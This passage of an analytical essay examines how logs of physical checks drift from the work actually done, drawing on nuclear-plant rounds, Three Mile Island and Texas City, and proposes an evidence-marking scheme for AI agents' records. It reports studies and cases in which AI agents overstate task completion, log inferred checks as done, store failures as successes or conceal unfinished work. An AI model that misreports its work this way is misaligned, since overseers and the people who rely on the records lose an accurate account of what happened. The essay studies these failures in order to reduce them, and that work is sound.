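No comparable figures seem to exist for people. The NRC counted sites with a mismatch, and the Boston prosecutors describe particular reports, but neither gives the share of skipped inspections that workers logged as done. So the experiments cannot show that agents keep worse records than the people they might replace.

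### What agents may change

It has always been easy to write a false entry. An operator could enter "SAT" from a chair. But people who skip a round usually know that they skipped it, and they risk their jobs by recording it as done. After the discoveries of 1992, at least one nuclear worker was dismissed and several resigned. Some people will leave the space blank because they know the check wasn't done or because they fear losing their jobs. An agent that infers from the schedule that a check was completed has no memory of skipping it and nothing to lose, so neither reason deters it.

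Agents also make it easier to invent details. If the charges are correct, the Boston inspectors had to look up train numbers and think of plausible durations, which took some effort each time. An agent with web access could add both to a year of inspection reports in minutes. Any field that an agent can fill in from a public source or with a typical value therefore stops being evidence that the work was done, even if it was decent evidence when a person had to fill it in.

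Agents' entries would probably also lack the irregularities that make supervisors suspicious. Managers at the nuclear plants noticed rounds that were too quick and second rounds that were sloppier than the first. An agent can write the thirtieth entry of the month as neatly as the first. Confident wording also already misleads AI judges that review such reports. A perfectly regular log can itself be a warning, since a real refrigerator warms up whenever someone leaves the door open. But only a reader who knows how refrigerator temperatures vary will notice, and a model that has learned from real logs may well make up an occasional reading of 5 °C.

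These are predictions. In a trade magazine opinion piece, *The False Comfort of Fast Compliance*, Tobin (2026) makes a similar one about workplace safety, warning that AI's speed can create false confidence unless someone reviews the documents and ties them to real hazard controls. There does not yet seem to be a published case of an organisation whose records of physical work stopped matching the work because agents wrote them. The closest equivalent to the Seabrook comparison would be to check an agent's log against door data from a real building, and nobody appears to have published that either.

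### Agents that read their own records

An agent can also treat its own earlier entries as evidence. This has already happened on a small scale. Claudius wrote notes about an invented meeting, Shaji and colleagues' robot stored failed attempts as successes, and some of Guo and colleagues' agents analysed documents they had made up.

Over months, the same process could do more damage. Suppose a barista reads the refrigerator's display on 1 March and reports 4 °C. On 2 March no report arrives, so the agent copies the previous day's figure into the log. If nobody intervenes, by the end of May the log will have 92 daily entries, all based on one reading. If someone asks in June whether the refrigerator keeps a steady temperature, the agent will find three months of identical values and could reasonably say yes. A second agent preparing a form for the insurer would use the same log, so its form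 would agree with the first agent's answer. That agreement would not be evidence of a steady temperature, because the log would show the same values even if the refrigerator had broken down on 3 March.

Copied entries also make the staff seem to do the check more often than they do. In the log with a ratio of 1.03, an agent would estimate that the staff make 97.7% of checks instead of 90%, so inferring the next check from the schedule would seem more justified. The error can then affect the work itself. An agent that plans shifts might see the 97.7% figure, conclude that the morning shift has time to spare, and shorten it. The staff would then skip more checks, but the log would hardly change, so the planning agent would have no reason to reverse its decision.

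People in a decoupled organisation have some protection against misleading records because they often know which ones to ignore. A barista knows that the temperature sheet gets filled in on Fridays, and a new manager soon hears about it. In Meyer and Rowan's account, this informal knowledge helps keep work going. An agent that has only the official record is like a manager who never talks to anyone. Power's accountants come to take their reports for granted despite knowing how much they distort, whereas an agent that reads a log may have no information about how people produced it.

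The less often something interrupts the loop, the more serious it becomes. A single real reading on 3 March would have corrected the log, and an agent that asks for one every few days would limit the damage.

### How agents could improve records

There is also a good case that agents will have the opposite effect. At Seabrook, the superintendent exposed the false rounds through the tedious work of comparing two lists by hand. An agent could compare every log entry with every door record each night with little effort. It could flag a round that took four minutes instead of twenty, or add up the time a shift's rounds require and report that nobody could finish them in one shift. In Boston, an agent might have compared the times in the inspection reports with the location of the inspectors' work phones, if the MBTA had collected that location data.

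Agents can also pursue missing information without getting tired or embarrassed. A manager who sees a blank in the log at the end of a long day may leave it, while an agent can message the barista at 08:10 and ask what the display shows. If the message prompts a check that the barista would otherwise have missed, the milk is safer even if nobody logs the reading. The improvement in Claudius's price quotes suggests that agents can do this kind of work when told to.

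But chasing missing entries can make a log less informative. In the log with a ratio of 49, 116 mornings out of 1,000 have no entry. Suppose the agent asks about all of them. The staff confirm the 18 checks they made but forgot to record. They also answer "done" for half of the 98 checks they skipped, because that ends the conversation. The log now has 951 entries, 51 of them false, and the chance that a "done" is true has fallen from 99.8% to 94.6%. At the plant where nobody could finish the rounds in time, an agent that kept asking for the missing ones would probably have collected more false entries.

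This problem would be smaller if the agent asked for something harder to supply without doing the check, such as a new photograph of the display. It would also help if the agent accepted "I didn't check" as an answer and the boss didn't follow up. Both depend on how the owner sets up the agent, and an owner who mainly wants a log without gaps has little reason to do either.

Comparing sources works only if at least one source changes with the work actually done and comes from neither the agent nor the people whose entries are being checked. In a café with no thermometer, an agent could compare the log with the schedule every night and find perfect agreement even if nobody had done the work. Even at the nuclear plants, the comparison covered only the areas that had computerised doors.

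### What would decide between the two

An organisation could test whether an agent makes its records track the work more or less closely by measuring, before and after it brings in the agent, how often a check is logged when it was done and how often when it was skipped. It would choose mornings at random, establish from an independent source whether the check took place, and only then open the log. Data-integrity rules require a traceable origin for each figure, but they do not show how often staff log a check they skipped.

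The number of mornings needed for the test depends on how often the staff skip checks. If they skip 10%, then 100 random mornings will include about ten skipped checks, plenty to distinguish an agent that marks 95% of them "done" from one that marks 2%. If they skip 1%, the same test takes about 1,000 mornings. The owner could save time by arranging some skipped checks, for instance by asking the barista to skip the check on ten secretly chosen mornings and checking the refrigerator personally instead. If the agent writes "done" on most of those mornings, the log is close to worthless as evidence of checks. If it writes "done" on none of them, the true rate at which it marks skipped checks "done" could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at that rate, a "done" entry would be nearly 4 times as likely after a real check as after a skipped one, enough to raise a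 reader's confidence that a check happened from 90% to about 97%.

The comparison should also include how often the work gets done. A café whose agent produces slightly less reliable entries but gets staff to make 99% of the checks instead of 90% may well have safer milk. The result for one café would not be enough to draw conclusions about a hospital or a railway, given how widely the ratio varied between Advani's airline and telecom tasks.

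Meyer and Rowan would predict that many organisations won't run such a test, since it can only embarrass managers who already have a tidy log. Much would then depend on what regulators do with the results. The NRC issued violation notices to every company whose logs had been falsified but fined none of them, partly because the companies had found the false entries themselves or through the audits that followed its first notice. It also warned that it might punish individuals directly next time. A company that expects this treatment has some reason to compare its agent's log with the door data before an inspector does.

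## What sensors can and cannot establish

The door records at the nuclear plants exposed false log entries because the locks registered each key card whether or not an operator reported a round. A café could check its refrigerator in a similar way by connecting a thermometer to its agent. The agent would then base its report of "4 °C" on a measurement instead of a schedule, which is much better as long as the thermometer works and measures the right thing. Power stations and oil refineries have relied on remote instruments for decades. Official reports on two accidents describe how operators with plenty of instruments came to believe false things about their equipment.

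### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but failed to close when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes a control room light that showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed and did not heed other indications.

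The Kemeny Commission notes that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was a response to the right problem, but it could not detect a stuck valve. It confirmed only that the command had been sent, so it would have looked the same whether the valve was open or shut.

The operators also misread a real measurement, the water level in a tank called the pressurizer. They were used to keeping that level at a specified point, and after emergency pumps started automatically, they worried that the system was filling up completely. They cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor core was uncovered. The pressurizer level was a poor guide to how much water covered the fuel. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve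 stuck open, so the light was only part of the cause.

The light shows why a sensor should measure the result of a command rather than the command itself. US regulators later required plants to give operators a direct indication of valve position, and NRC's *References and Guidance* still lists a rule on the "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position". EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, evaluated acoustic sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or its piping, where escaping steam is much louder than the normal background noise. A position sensor shows whether the valve has moved, while an acoustic sensor comes closer to showing whether steam is escaping, which is what operators need to know.

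The same confusion could easily arise with an agent's tools. A networked refrigerator might return a "temperature" of 4 °C that is only the setting someone chose, not a measurement. The café's owner can check which it is by leaving a thermometer inside, propping the door open for a while and seeing whether both numbers change.

### The level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot tower for separating hydrocarbons. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the tower's liquid level as shown on the operators' screens with the level investigators later calculated.

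| Time | Displayed level | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Unlike the valve light, this instrument was connected to what it was supposed to measure. It measured the liquid level by how much buoyancy reduced the weight of a body hanging in the liquid. It covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Once the body was fully submerged, more liquid added no buoyancy, so the reading could no longer rise.

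It could still fall, because hot liquid is less dense and provides less buoyancy. CSB's tests showed that, when fully covered, the instrument would read 100% in liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The reading was roughly proportional to density:

reading = 100% × specific gravity / 0.705

At the temperature in the base of the tower when it overflowed, the liquid's specific gravity was about 0.55. That gives a reading of 78%, or 7.9 feet, which is what the screen showed. The instrument was by then in effect measuring density, so heating the liquid lowered the displayed level while making the liquid expand up the tower.

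The operator had no particular reason to find this odd, since he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm was silent, which he took as confirmation. He also believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range.

The lesson is to check that an instrument is valid under current conditions. The data sheet for calibrating this one dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. Better calibration would have kept the reading from falling so misleadingly, but the instrument still could not have distinguished 10 feet of liquid from 150. A reading at the top of its range can show at most that the level is at least nine feet. The liquid had risen above that range in 15 of the unit's last 19 startups.

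### Checking a reading

Engineers have several standard ways to test a reading before relying on it. The simplest use only the instrument's own data, and the others compare the reading with information from outside the instrument.

| Check | A fault it would catch in the café | Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value possible? | A refrigerator at 900 °C | The level passed |
| Is the value still changing? | Exactly 4.1 °C for a week | The level passed |
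| Is it changing at a believable speed? | Milk that warms by 10 °C in a minute | The level passed |
| Does it fit the equipment's other settings? | A compressor drawing power while switched off | The outflow meter failed |
| Does a separate instrument agree? | Two thermometers that differ by 5 °C | No working instrument to compare |
| Do the quantities add up? | More milk used than anyone delivered | The level failed |

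The check for frozen values relies on fluctuation in real measurements. A refrigerator warms and cools slightly as its compressor switches on and off. If successive readings match to a tenth of a degree 30% of the time, and each match is independent of the last, ten identical readings in a row should occur about once in 50,000 tries (0.3⁹). But a thermometer that reports only whole degrees may correctly give the same figure all day, so the number of identical readings that triggers the check has to suit the instrument.

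At Texas City, the flow meter on the tower's outlet showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a valve that the operator knew was shut. Software could have flagged the contradiction at once, but it would have taken a person or another measurement to find out whether the flow reading or the valve position was wrong.

Separate instruments help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two thermometers each give a false reading 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 readings. If half of each thermometer's faults come from a shared cause, such as a power supply, both are wrong about once in 200. When two instruments disagree, their readings don't show which one is right, so critical equipment often has three.

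The Texas City tower had three ways of detecting a high level. The second was the alarm that stayed silent, and the third was a sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, which had been too dirty to see through for years. CSB found that leaking valves had prevented technicians from removing the level instrument for repair, and probably from cleaning the glass. One maintenance problem had therefore probably disabled two of the three.

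The alarm also had a weakness, since silence could mean either a safe level or a broken alarm. If an alarm fails to sound 10% of the time when the level is high, its silence is ten times as likely at a safe level as at a dangerous one. If it never works, its silence is no evidence that the level is safe. A thermometer that transmits a reading every five minutes makes this kind of failure easier to notice, because the readings stop when the transmitter fails.

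Tests can also miss a sensor's fault. Another alarm, on the drum that received the escaping liquid, had a float with a hole in it. Technicians tested this alarm every six months, typically by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which checked the switch but not whether liquid would lift the float.

Maintenance records also showed several closed work orders for the tower's silent alarm. The workers said nobody had completed the repairs, and one order listed no labour or materials. An agent that checked the database before the startup could have reported "alarm repaired" and cited a genuine record.

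### When inflow, outflow and level disagree

The last check in the table, a mass balance, uses the fact that liquid entering a tank must either leave it or stay inside:

change in contents = inflow − outflow

Suppose a dairy has a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres. For one hour, one meter shows 50 litres a minute going in and another shows 30 litres a minute coming out. The contents should have grown by (50 − 30) × 60 = 1,200 litres, which would raise the level by 60 cm. The level gauge shows a rise of only 10 cm, or 200 litres, which leaves 1,000 litres unaccounted for.

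The next step is to estimate how large a discrepancy ordinary instrument errors could produce. If each flow meter is accurate to 2% and each of the two level readings to 1 cm, the typical errors are 60 litres for the inflow, 36 for the outflow and 28 for the change in level. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 75 litres. The discrepancy is 13 times that, so something other than ordinary instrument error must be causing it.

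Suppose a tank's flow meters read 50 litres a minute in and 30 out, which should have raised the level by 60 cm, but the level gauge shows a rise of only 10 cm. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not what. The true inflow could be 33 litres a minute, or the true outflow 47. The level gauge could be stuck, with the tank half a metre fuller than it appears. All the instruments could also be right and the tank leaking. A second level gauge would help narrow this down. If it shows a rise of 60 cm, the first gauge is probably at fault. If it shows 10 cm, someone should check the floor under the tank for a leak.

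A balance that adds up is weaker evidence than one that doesn't. If both meters read 10 litres a minute too high, the errors cancel and the balance looks perfect. A small leak can also go unnoticed. A leak of 1 litre a minute is 2% of the inflow, so it produces the same readings as an inflow meter that reads 2% high, and longer monitoring can't tell the two apart.

At Texas City, comparing the flows with the level would have taken only simple arithmetic. At 10:10, the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Even if that false outflow reading had been correct, the tower would have gained about 660 barrels an hour, or roughly 2,000 over three hours, yet the displayed level fell. The operator did not know that the night shift had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers, so he expected them to take up some liquid. A small mismatch might therefore not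 have worried him, but one of 2,000 barrels probably would have.

The operator would have had to calculate the balance himself, since the screens showed inflow and outflow on separate pages and the startup procedure did not tell him to compare them. He was also running three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. An agent could do this calculation every minute without getting tired. But when the figures conflict, it would need to report "1,000 litres unaccounted for", and a form with a single box for the tank's contents gives it a reason to choose one instrument's reading and ignore the others.

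### Measured and estimated values

If the level gauge breaks, the dairy can still calculate the level from the last good reading and the two flow meters. Engineers call software that does this a soft sensor. It estimates an unmeasured quantity by applying a model to measured ones.

An estimate can be much more accurate than a measurement. In CSB's account, the 158 feet was estimated after the accident, while the 7.9 feet came from an instrument. But errors in an estimate can accumulate. If the dairy's inflow meter reads 2% high, the error in the estimated level grows by 3 cm an hour, and the estimate is 72 cm too high after a day. A level gauge that was off by 1 cm would still be off by about 1 cm.

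The café's owner might want the temperature of the milk when the thermometer measures only the air. Milk warms slowly, and a common approximation is

milk temperature = air temperature − (air temperature − starting temperature) × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the air warmed up and τ describes how slowly the milk responds. Suppose τ is five hours, the milk starts at 4 °C and the door stands ajar for two hours with the air at 12 °C. The milk should then be at about 6.6 °C. If a barista has just put in a crate that spent the morning on the pavement, the estimate is wrong, and nothing in the air temperature would reveal it.

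Most instruments use a simple model to produce a reading. The level instrument at Texas City measured a weight and converted it into a level by assuming a density. Measuring and estimating therefore differ partly in degree, but the difference still matters to someone reading a log, because an estimate usually depends on more assumptions about conditions that day. A reader who sees "milk 6.6 °C, estimated from air temperature" knows what to question.

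Software can create estimates without anyone intending it. Plant databases often fill gaps by drawing a straight line between stored readings. An agent that asks for the temperature at 08:00 may get 4.0 °C because the thermometer read 3.8 at 06:00 and 4.2 at 10:00, even if it was offline in between. Some systems attach a quality code to each value, but the code helps only if the tool passes it on to the agent.

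Estimates can also make checks circular. If software replaces a broken thermometer's readings with values calculated from a neighbouring one, the two will agree perfectly, and an agent that compared them would mistake one measurement for two independent ones.

### Agents with plant data

Researchers have begun to test how well language models use this kind of data. *AssetOpsBench*, from a team led by IBM (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gave agents a simulated environment built from real records of four chillers and two air-handling units, including 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. The agents had to answer 141 questions of the kind an engineer might ask.

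One question is about the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in a particular week. The chiller was not running, so its recorded power input is exactly 0.0 for days. The right response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast. A check for frozen values would flag the same readings, which would be misleading if the zeros are genuine. The temperature of the water leaving the chiller might show whether the chiller was off or the power meter had failed.

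The best model, gpt-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when a lead agent could call specialist agents one at a time, but only 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. A language model graded the tasks, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 40.

Patel and colleagues ran an automated search of 881 runs for new kinds of failure and found 122 cases of "Overstatement of Task Completion". They give this as 23.8%, which implies a total of about 513 rather than 881. If each case came from a different run, about 14% of the runs were affected. Agents with access to sensor data still claimed to have finished work they had not finished.

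Agents had failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of cases, so the researchers let the specialist agents ask the lead agent questions. This raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

A later study, *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), describes an expanded benchmark of 467 scenarios and still puts the best published completion rate at about 65%. The failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining data from several sources or tracing how pieces of equipment are related. A mass balance on a real plant requires both combining data and tracing those relationships. But gpt-4.1 is several generations old, and current models may do considerably better. Ordinary software can also calculate the balance, leaving the agent to explain the result.

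Patel and colleagues also tested their approach on 42 scenarios from Asset Health, a system in live industrial use. The results were nearly perfect, and a domain expert confirmed that more than 90% were correct. But on 15 scenarios about train compressor faults, the completion rate was only 26.7%, so success in one industrial setting is weak evidence of success in another.

The Asset Health scenarios came from work orders, so the high score is only weak evidence that agents get physical facts right. A work order can describe a repair that never happened, as with the alarm at Texas City, and an agent can still summarise it perfectly. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to check the agent's answers against the machines.

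### Robots that read gauges

Many industrial instruments have no network connection, so someone has to walk up to the dial and read it. This is one reason people still do rounds. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can make such rounds and photograph the instruments. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads the photographs.

To read a pressure gauge, the model first zooms in on small details. It then marks points on the image, such as the tip of the needle and the nearest tick marks, and runs code to calculate the proportions. Finally, it interprets the result using the unit printed on the dial. In Google's test, the previous version read 23% of instruments successfully. The new version read 86%, or 93% with the zooming and calculation steps. Google presented a successor in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu,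 2026) calls it "a step change in video understanding".

An accuracy of 93% is impressive for a task that models could barely do one version ago, but it could still produce many false alarms in a plant where faults are rare. Suppose one gauge in 100 is out of range, and half of the model's misreadings make a normal gauge look abnormal. Of every 100 gauges, about 3.5 would raise a false alarm and 0.9 a true one, so only about one alarm in five would be real. A second photograph from another angle might remove most of the false alarms.

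Unreadable instruments are a harder test. The model can estimate how full a sight glass is, but at Texas City a photograph of the sight glass would have shown dark residue. Graesser and Xu do not report how often the model declines to read an instrument it cannot see clearly. They do report that, when asked to point to a wheelbarrow that was not in a picture, the new model pointed to nothing, while the old one pointed to one anyway. Whether a model declines when it should needs to be tested separately, since the medical model in Hao and Floresca's study often kept giving diagnoses from badly degraded images.

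A robot that reads an instrument perfectly will still report a wrong value if the instrument is wrong. In the Texas City control room, it would have read the same misleading 7.9 feet from the screen, and at Three Mile Island it would have correctly reported the state of a misleading valve light. But a robot can also take a time-stamped picture at the gauge, which is better evidence of a visit than "SAT" on a log sheet and lets someone check the reading months later.

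### What a thermometer leaves out

A reading from a working thermometer in a café fridge supports the statement "the air near the sensor was at 4 °C at 07:55". It does not show that the milk in the door was equally cold, although a second or better-placed sensor could. It also does not show that anyone inspected the door seal.

More sensors can provide better evidence that someone inspected the seal, but they can't prove it. A switch on the door records when someone opened it, but the person may have been fetching milk. A camera could show a barista bending down beside the seal for ten seconds, which would be good evidence of an inspection, though people can look at a seal without noticing a crack. Inspecting a seal also takes attention and judgement, and the person is usually the best source of information about both.

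The café could try to replace the inspection with sensors. If the purpose is to keep milk cold, a thermometer checks that more directly than looking at the seal, and it does so all night. But staff inspect the seal to find damage before the milk gets warm. A failing seal makes the compressor run longer, so an agent with power data might detect the problem early. It could then truthfully write "compressor running 30% more than last month, possible seal problem", which is useful, but it still could not truthfully write "seal inspected".

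Some faults also have no sensor because nobody anticipated them. A person who goes to check a thermometer may notice a puddle, a smell or a mouse. For an agent that relies on instruments, the absence of a warning is evidence only about what those instruments can detect. An owner who cancels the morning check because sensors monitor the refrigerator loses these other observations, probably without realising that the café depended on them.

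### Costs and surveillance

A café can often afford a sensor. If a networked thermometer costs $150 a year including upkeep, it costs about 41 cents a day, less than the dollar of staff time assumed earlier for one manual check. In a refinery, maintaining a sensor can matter more than buying it. The Texas City tower already had three instruments that could have revealed the problem, but they failed because people had not repaired, cleaned or correctly set them. A fourth instrument maintained in the same way might have added little.

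More sensors also mean more alarms. At Three Mile Island, over 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. An agent may help by grouping related alarms and identifying which reading started the sequence, provided it doesn't hide an important alarm.

Relying on people instead of instruments also has drawbacks. CSB quotes a 2004 strategy document in which the refinery's managers chose, where possible, to depend on people and procedures rather than new hardware. They had also been reducing the number of operators for years. An organisation can reasonably choose people over sensors for a check, but then it has to employ enough of them and give them enough time to sleep.

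The objection about surveillance is more serious, and it applies more to some sensors than to others. A camera above the refrigerator films the barista all day to document an inspection that takes ten seconds. Staff may reasonably think the record doesn't justify the filming, especially if the boss can also use the video to time their breaks. A thermometer in the refrigerator is less intrusive, but it still reveals something about people, since the temperature jumps each time somebody opens the door.

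The Texas City refinery's computers had stored years of startups in which operators departed from the written procedure, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of these departures. A manager who had looked at the data could have used it to discipline the operators. CSB's account suggests that the data were evidence of a bad procedure at least as much as of disobedient staff, and would have been better used to find the procedure's faults. The operators kept the level high because they feared that a low one would damage the furnace, and the procedure did not deal with the large swings they faced.

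For most records, measuring the equipment is the least intrusive choice and also the more informative one, because it directly tests the condition people care about. If the record has to show that someone did something, a worker can send a photograph of the display, which captures one moment chosen by the worker. Continuous monitoring of people is easier to justify when a skipped inspection could kill passengers and other evidence is easy to fake, as prosecutors allege happened with train numbers in Boston. A café's door seal falls far short of justifying that, and the café's owner can accept a log with the entry "seal: not inspected today".

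## How to mark claims that have not been verified

The entry "seal: not inspected today" distinguishes a seal that nobody examined from one that somebody found intact. Many logs use the same blank or "OK" for both. Weather stations and factories had this problem long before AI agents did, and parts of their solutions would work for an agent's records.

### Codes for missing weather data

Airports issue routine weather reports in a code called METAR, and at many airports an automated station writes them from its sensor readings. Under *Federal Meteorological Handbook No. 1* (2005), the US rulebook for these reports, the station leaves out any element that "does not occur, or cannot be observed." A report that doesn't mention a thunderstorm could therefore mean either that there was none or that the lightning detector was broken.

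Status codes at the end of the report remove the ambiguity. TSNO means that thunderstorm information is not available, so a pilot who sees it knows to check another source for storms. The handbook's list of abbreviations defines PWINO as meaning that the sensor for identifying precipitation is not available. The National Weather Service's reference card, *metar code format*, lists similar codes for other sensors, and a dollar sign as a maintenance indicator.

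A station can add these codes only for failures it detects. If a lightning detector stopped registering lightning but still passed its self-test, the station would presumably report neither a thunderstorm nor TSNO.

### Status codes in industrial data

OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and software, attaches a status code to each value. Good means software can use the value, Uncertain means the value might not suit some purposes, and Bad means software cannot use it. *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists more specific codes that give the reason.

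| Code | Meaning | Example in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable | Contact with the source has failed, and this is the last good value | The thermometer went offline at 06:00, and the screen still shows 4 °C |
| Uncertain_SubstituteValue | Somebody overwrote the value by hand | The owner typed in 4 °C |
| Uncertain_SubNormal | Too few of the required sources are Good | One of two thermometers has failed |
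| Uncertain_SimulatedValue | The value is simulated | A developer's test program supplied 4 °C |
| Bad_SensorFailure | The sensor has failed | No temperature |

The last row has no temperature because the standard requires software to return an empty value whenever the status is Bad, so an agent has no number to copy into the log.

With a last usable value, the time stamp shows when the software last checked the connection. The time when anyone last knew the value to be true "is no longer available", so a reading of 4 °C could be ten minutes or ten days old. Another code, Good_LocalOverride, typically means that somebody has disconnected the input and entered a number by hand. An operator may have an excellent reason to do that, but an agent that receives only the word "Good" would mistake the typed number for a measurement.

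Like the weather codes, these codes depend on a device's ability to detect its own faults. One Uncertain code covers values at the limit of a sensor's range. It would not have applied at Texas City, where the level instrument showed 78% of its range while the tower overflowed.

### Languages that mark the source of a statement

Some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar, which linguists call evidentiality. Turkish has one past-tense ending broadly for events the speaker witnessed and another for events the speaker heard about or worked out. Tuyuca, spoken in the north-west Amazon, has five sets of verb endings, which show whether the speaker saw the event, heard or otherwise sensed it, inferred it from traces, learned of it from someone else, or assumes it from what usually happens. Speakers of either language can choose the wrong ending, but a Tuyuca speaker who reports that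 Elin checked the refrigerator has to choose one, whereas an English speaker can leave the source out without anyone noticing.

Basu (2026) applies a similar classification to AI agents in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The classification comes from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that analysed the sources of knowledge, and sorts an agent's claims into direct tool output, inference, comparison, testimony from an outside source, absence, and claims with no evidence. Giving absence its own class is particularly useful. "No emails found" counts as supported only if the agent ran a search that returned nothing. By the same rule, "no leaks" in a café's log would count as supported only if somebody had looked at the floor.

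### A scheme for agents

A marking scheme for agents could combine these ideas. The one described here is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. Each claim about a physical operation would carry four pieces of information:

- its ground, which is measured, reported by a named person, inferred, assumed or not known;
- its source, such as an instrument or a message;
- the time of the observation, which may differ from the time of writing;
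- an expiry time, after which nobody should use it as a statement about the present.

Three rules would govern how marks change:

1. A summary takes the weakest mark among the claims it depends on.
2. Only new evidence can raise a mark.
3. An empty field stays empty.

The marks are listed by how directly a reader can trace a claim to an observation, from most to least direct. A claim with a mark lower on the list may still be more likely to be true. For example, an assumption about a reliable refrigerator may be right more often than a reading from a cheap thermometer.

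The first rule keeps a guess from going unmarked in a monthly summary. If 29 daily temperatures are measured and one is assumed, "below 8 °C every day this month" is an assumed claim. A better summary is "below 8 °C on the 29 days with a reading", which is a measured claim. But the rule doesn't make long summaries as reliable as their parts. If each of 30 measured claims is independently true 99% of the time, the chance that all 30 are true is 74% (0.99³⁰).

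Under the second rule, an agent can't raise a mark by rewording a claim, copying it into another document or finding a second document that agrees with it. Agreement counts only if the second document has its own source. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, tested software meant to recognise copies of one story across websites by comparing their wording. It caught every copy with light edits, 40% of those with about 30% of the words changed, and none once the clauses had been restructured. An agent that rewrites a log entry for an insurer could easily change it that much, so it is safer to keep the original source attached to the claim than to rely on detecting copies later.

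The third rule requires forms to accept "not known" as an answer, much as Axon's police reports contain bracketed blanks. An agent that still needs a working temperature, for instance to plan deliveries, can use 4 °C for that purpose and mark it "assumed". The temperature field in a log is for readings, so it stays blank if there is no reading.

To set an expiry time, the café could use the formula for how quickly milk warms. Suppose the milk is at 5 °C and must stay below 8 °C, the room is at 20 °C, and the milk responds with a time constant of five hours. If the refrigerator failed completely just after the reading, the milk would reach the limit after

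5 × ln((20 − 5) / (20 − 8)) ≈ 1.1 hours

A reading taken at 08:40 would therefore expire at about 09:45. After that, the record that the display showed 5 °C at 08:40 is still valid, but it can no longer be used as evidence that the milk is cold.

### The refrigerator entry rewritten

The original log entry was "Refrigerator checked 08:00, 4 °C, OK", based on a schedule and a message that said "all good this morning". Suppose Elin sent the message at 08:10. Under the scheme, the entry becomes:

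| Claim | Value | Ground | Source | Observed | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the café | "All good this morning" | Reported by Elin | Message sent at 08:10 | Time not given | End of shift |
| Somebody checked the refrigerator | Probably | Inferred | Schedule and message | No observation | Never |
| Temperature at 08:00 | | Not known | None | No observation | |
| Temperature within the limit | | Not known | None | No observation | |

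This version is longer and less satisfying than the original, but it makes the useful next step obvious, so the agent asks Elin for the temperature. At 08:40 she sends a photograph of the display, which shows 5 °C.

Under the first rule, the agent marks the new temperature as "reported by Elin" and attaches the photograph. A thermometer produced the figure, but the claim that this refrigerator was at 5 °C at 08:40 also depends on the photograph being new and showing the right refrigerator, and the agent has only Elin's word for both. The statement that the temperature was within the limit rests on the same evidence and gets the same mark. The agent should also note that it read the display itself, so that someone can check the picture if the figure looks odd.

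The agent adds these claims as new lines and leaves the 08:00 temperature blank, because the photograph doesn't directly show the temperature at that time. Anyone who needs a figure for 08:00 can infer that it was probably close to 5 °C. The mark would have risen in the same way if the display had shown 11 °C, because it describes the evidence, not whether the reading is good.

A reading from a networked thermometer would get the mark "measured", but someone still has to confirm that the thermometer is inside the refrigerator. The owner could test this once and record who tested it and when.

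### Marks written by the model

The easiest way to get claims marked is to ask the agent to mark them. Basu added an instruction telling models to label each claim with its source. About 92% of responses from Claude complied, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from models with downloadable weights. A response counted as compliant if it had the labels, even if they were wrong. A model could, for example, label a guess as tool output.

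Without such an instruction, a model's wording is a poor guide to its evidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was removed, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the other 471 times, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated which subject the model had assumed.

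Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. These figures may differ for agents that write logs, because the questions tested general and specialist knowledge, such as geography and medicine, and the models were set to use little or no reasoning.

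### Why asking for honesty is not enough

It is worthwhile for an owner to tell the agent to be honest. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, this reduced concealment but did not end it. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues asked agents to state the scope of their reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

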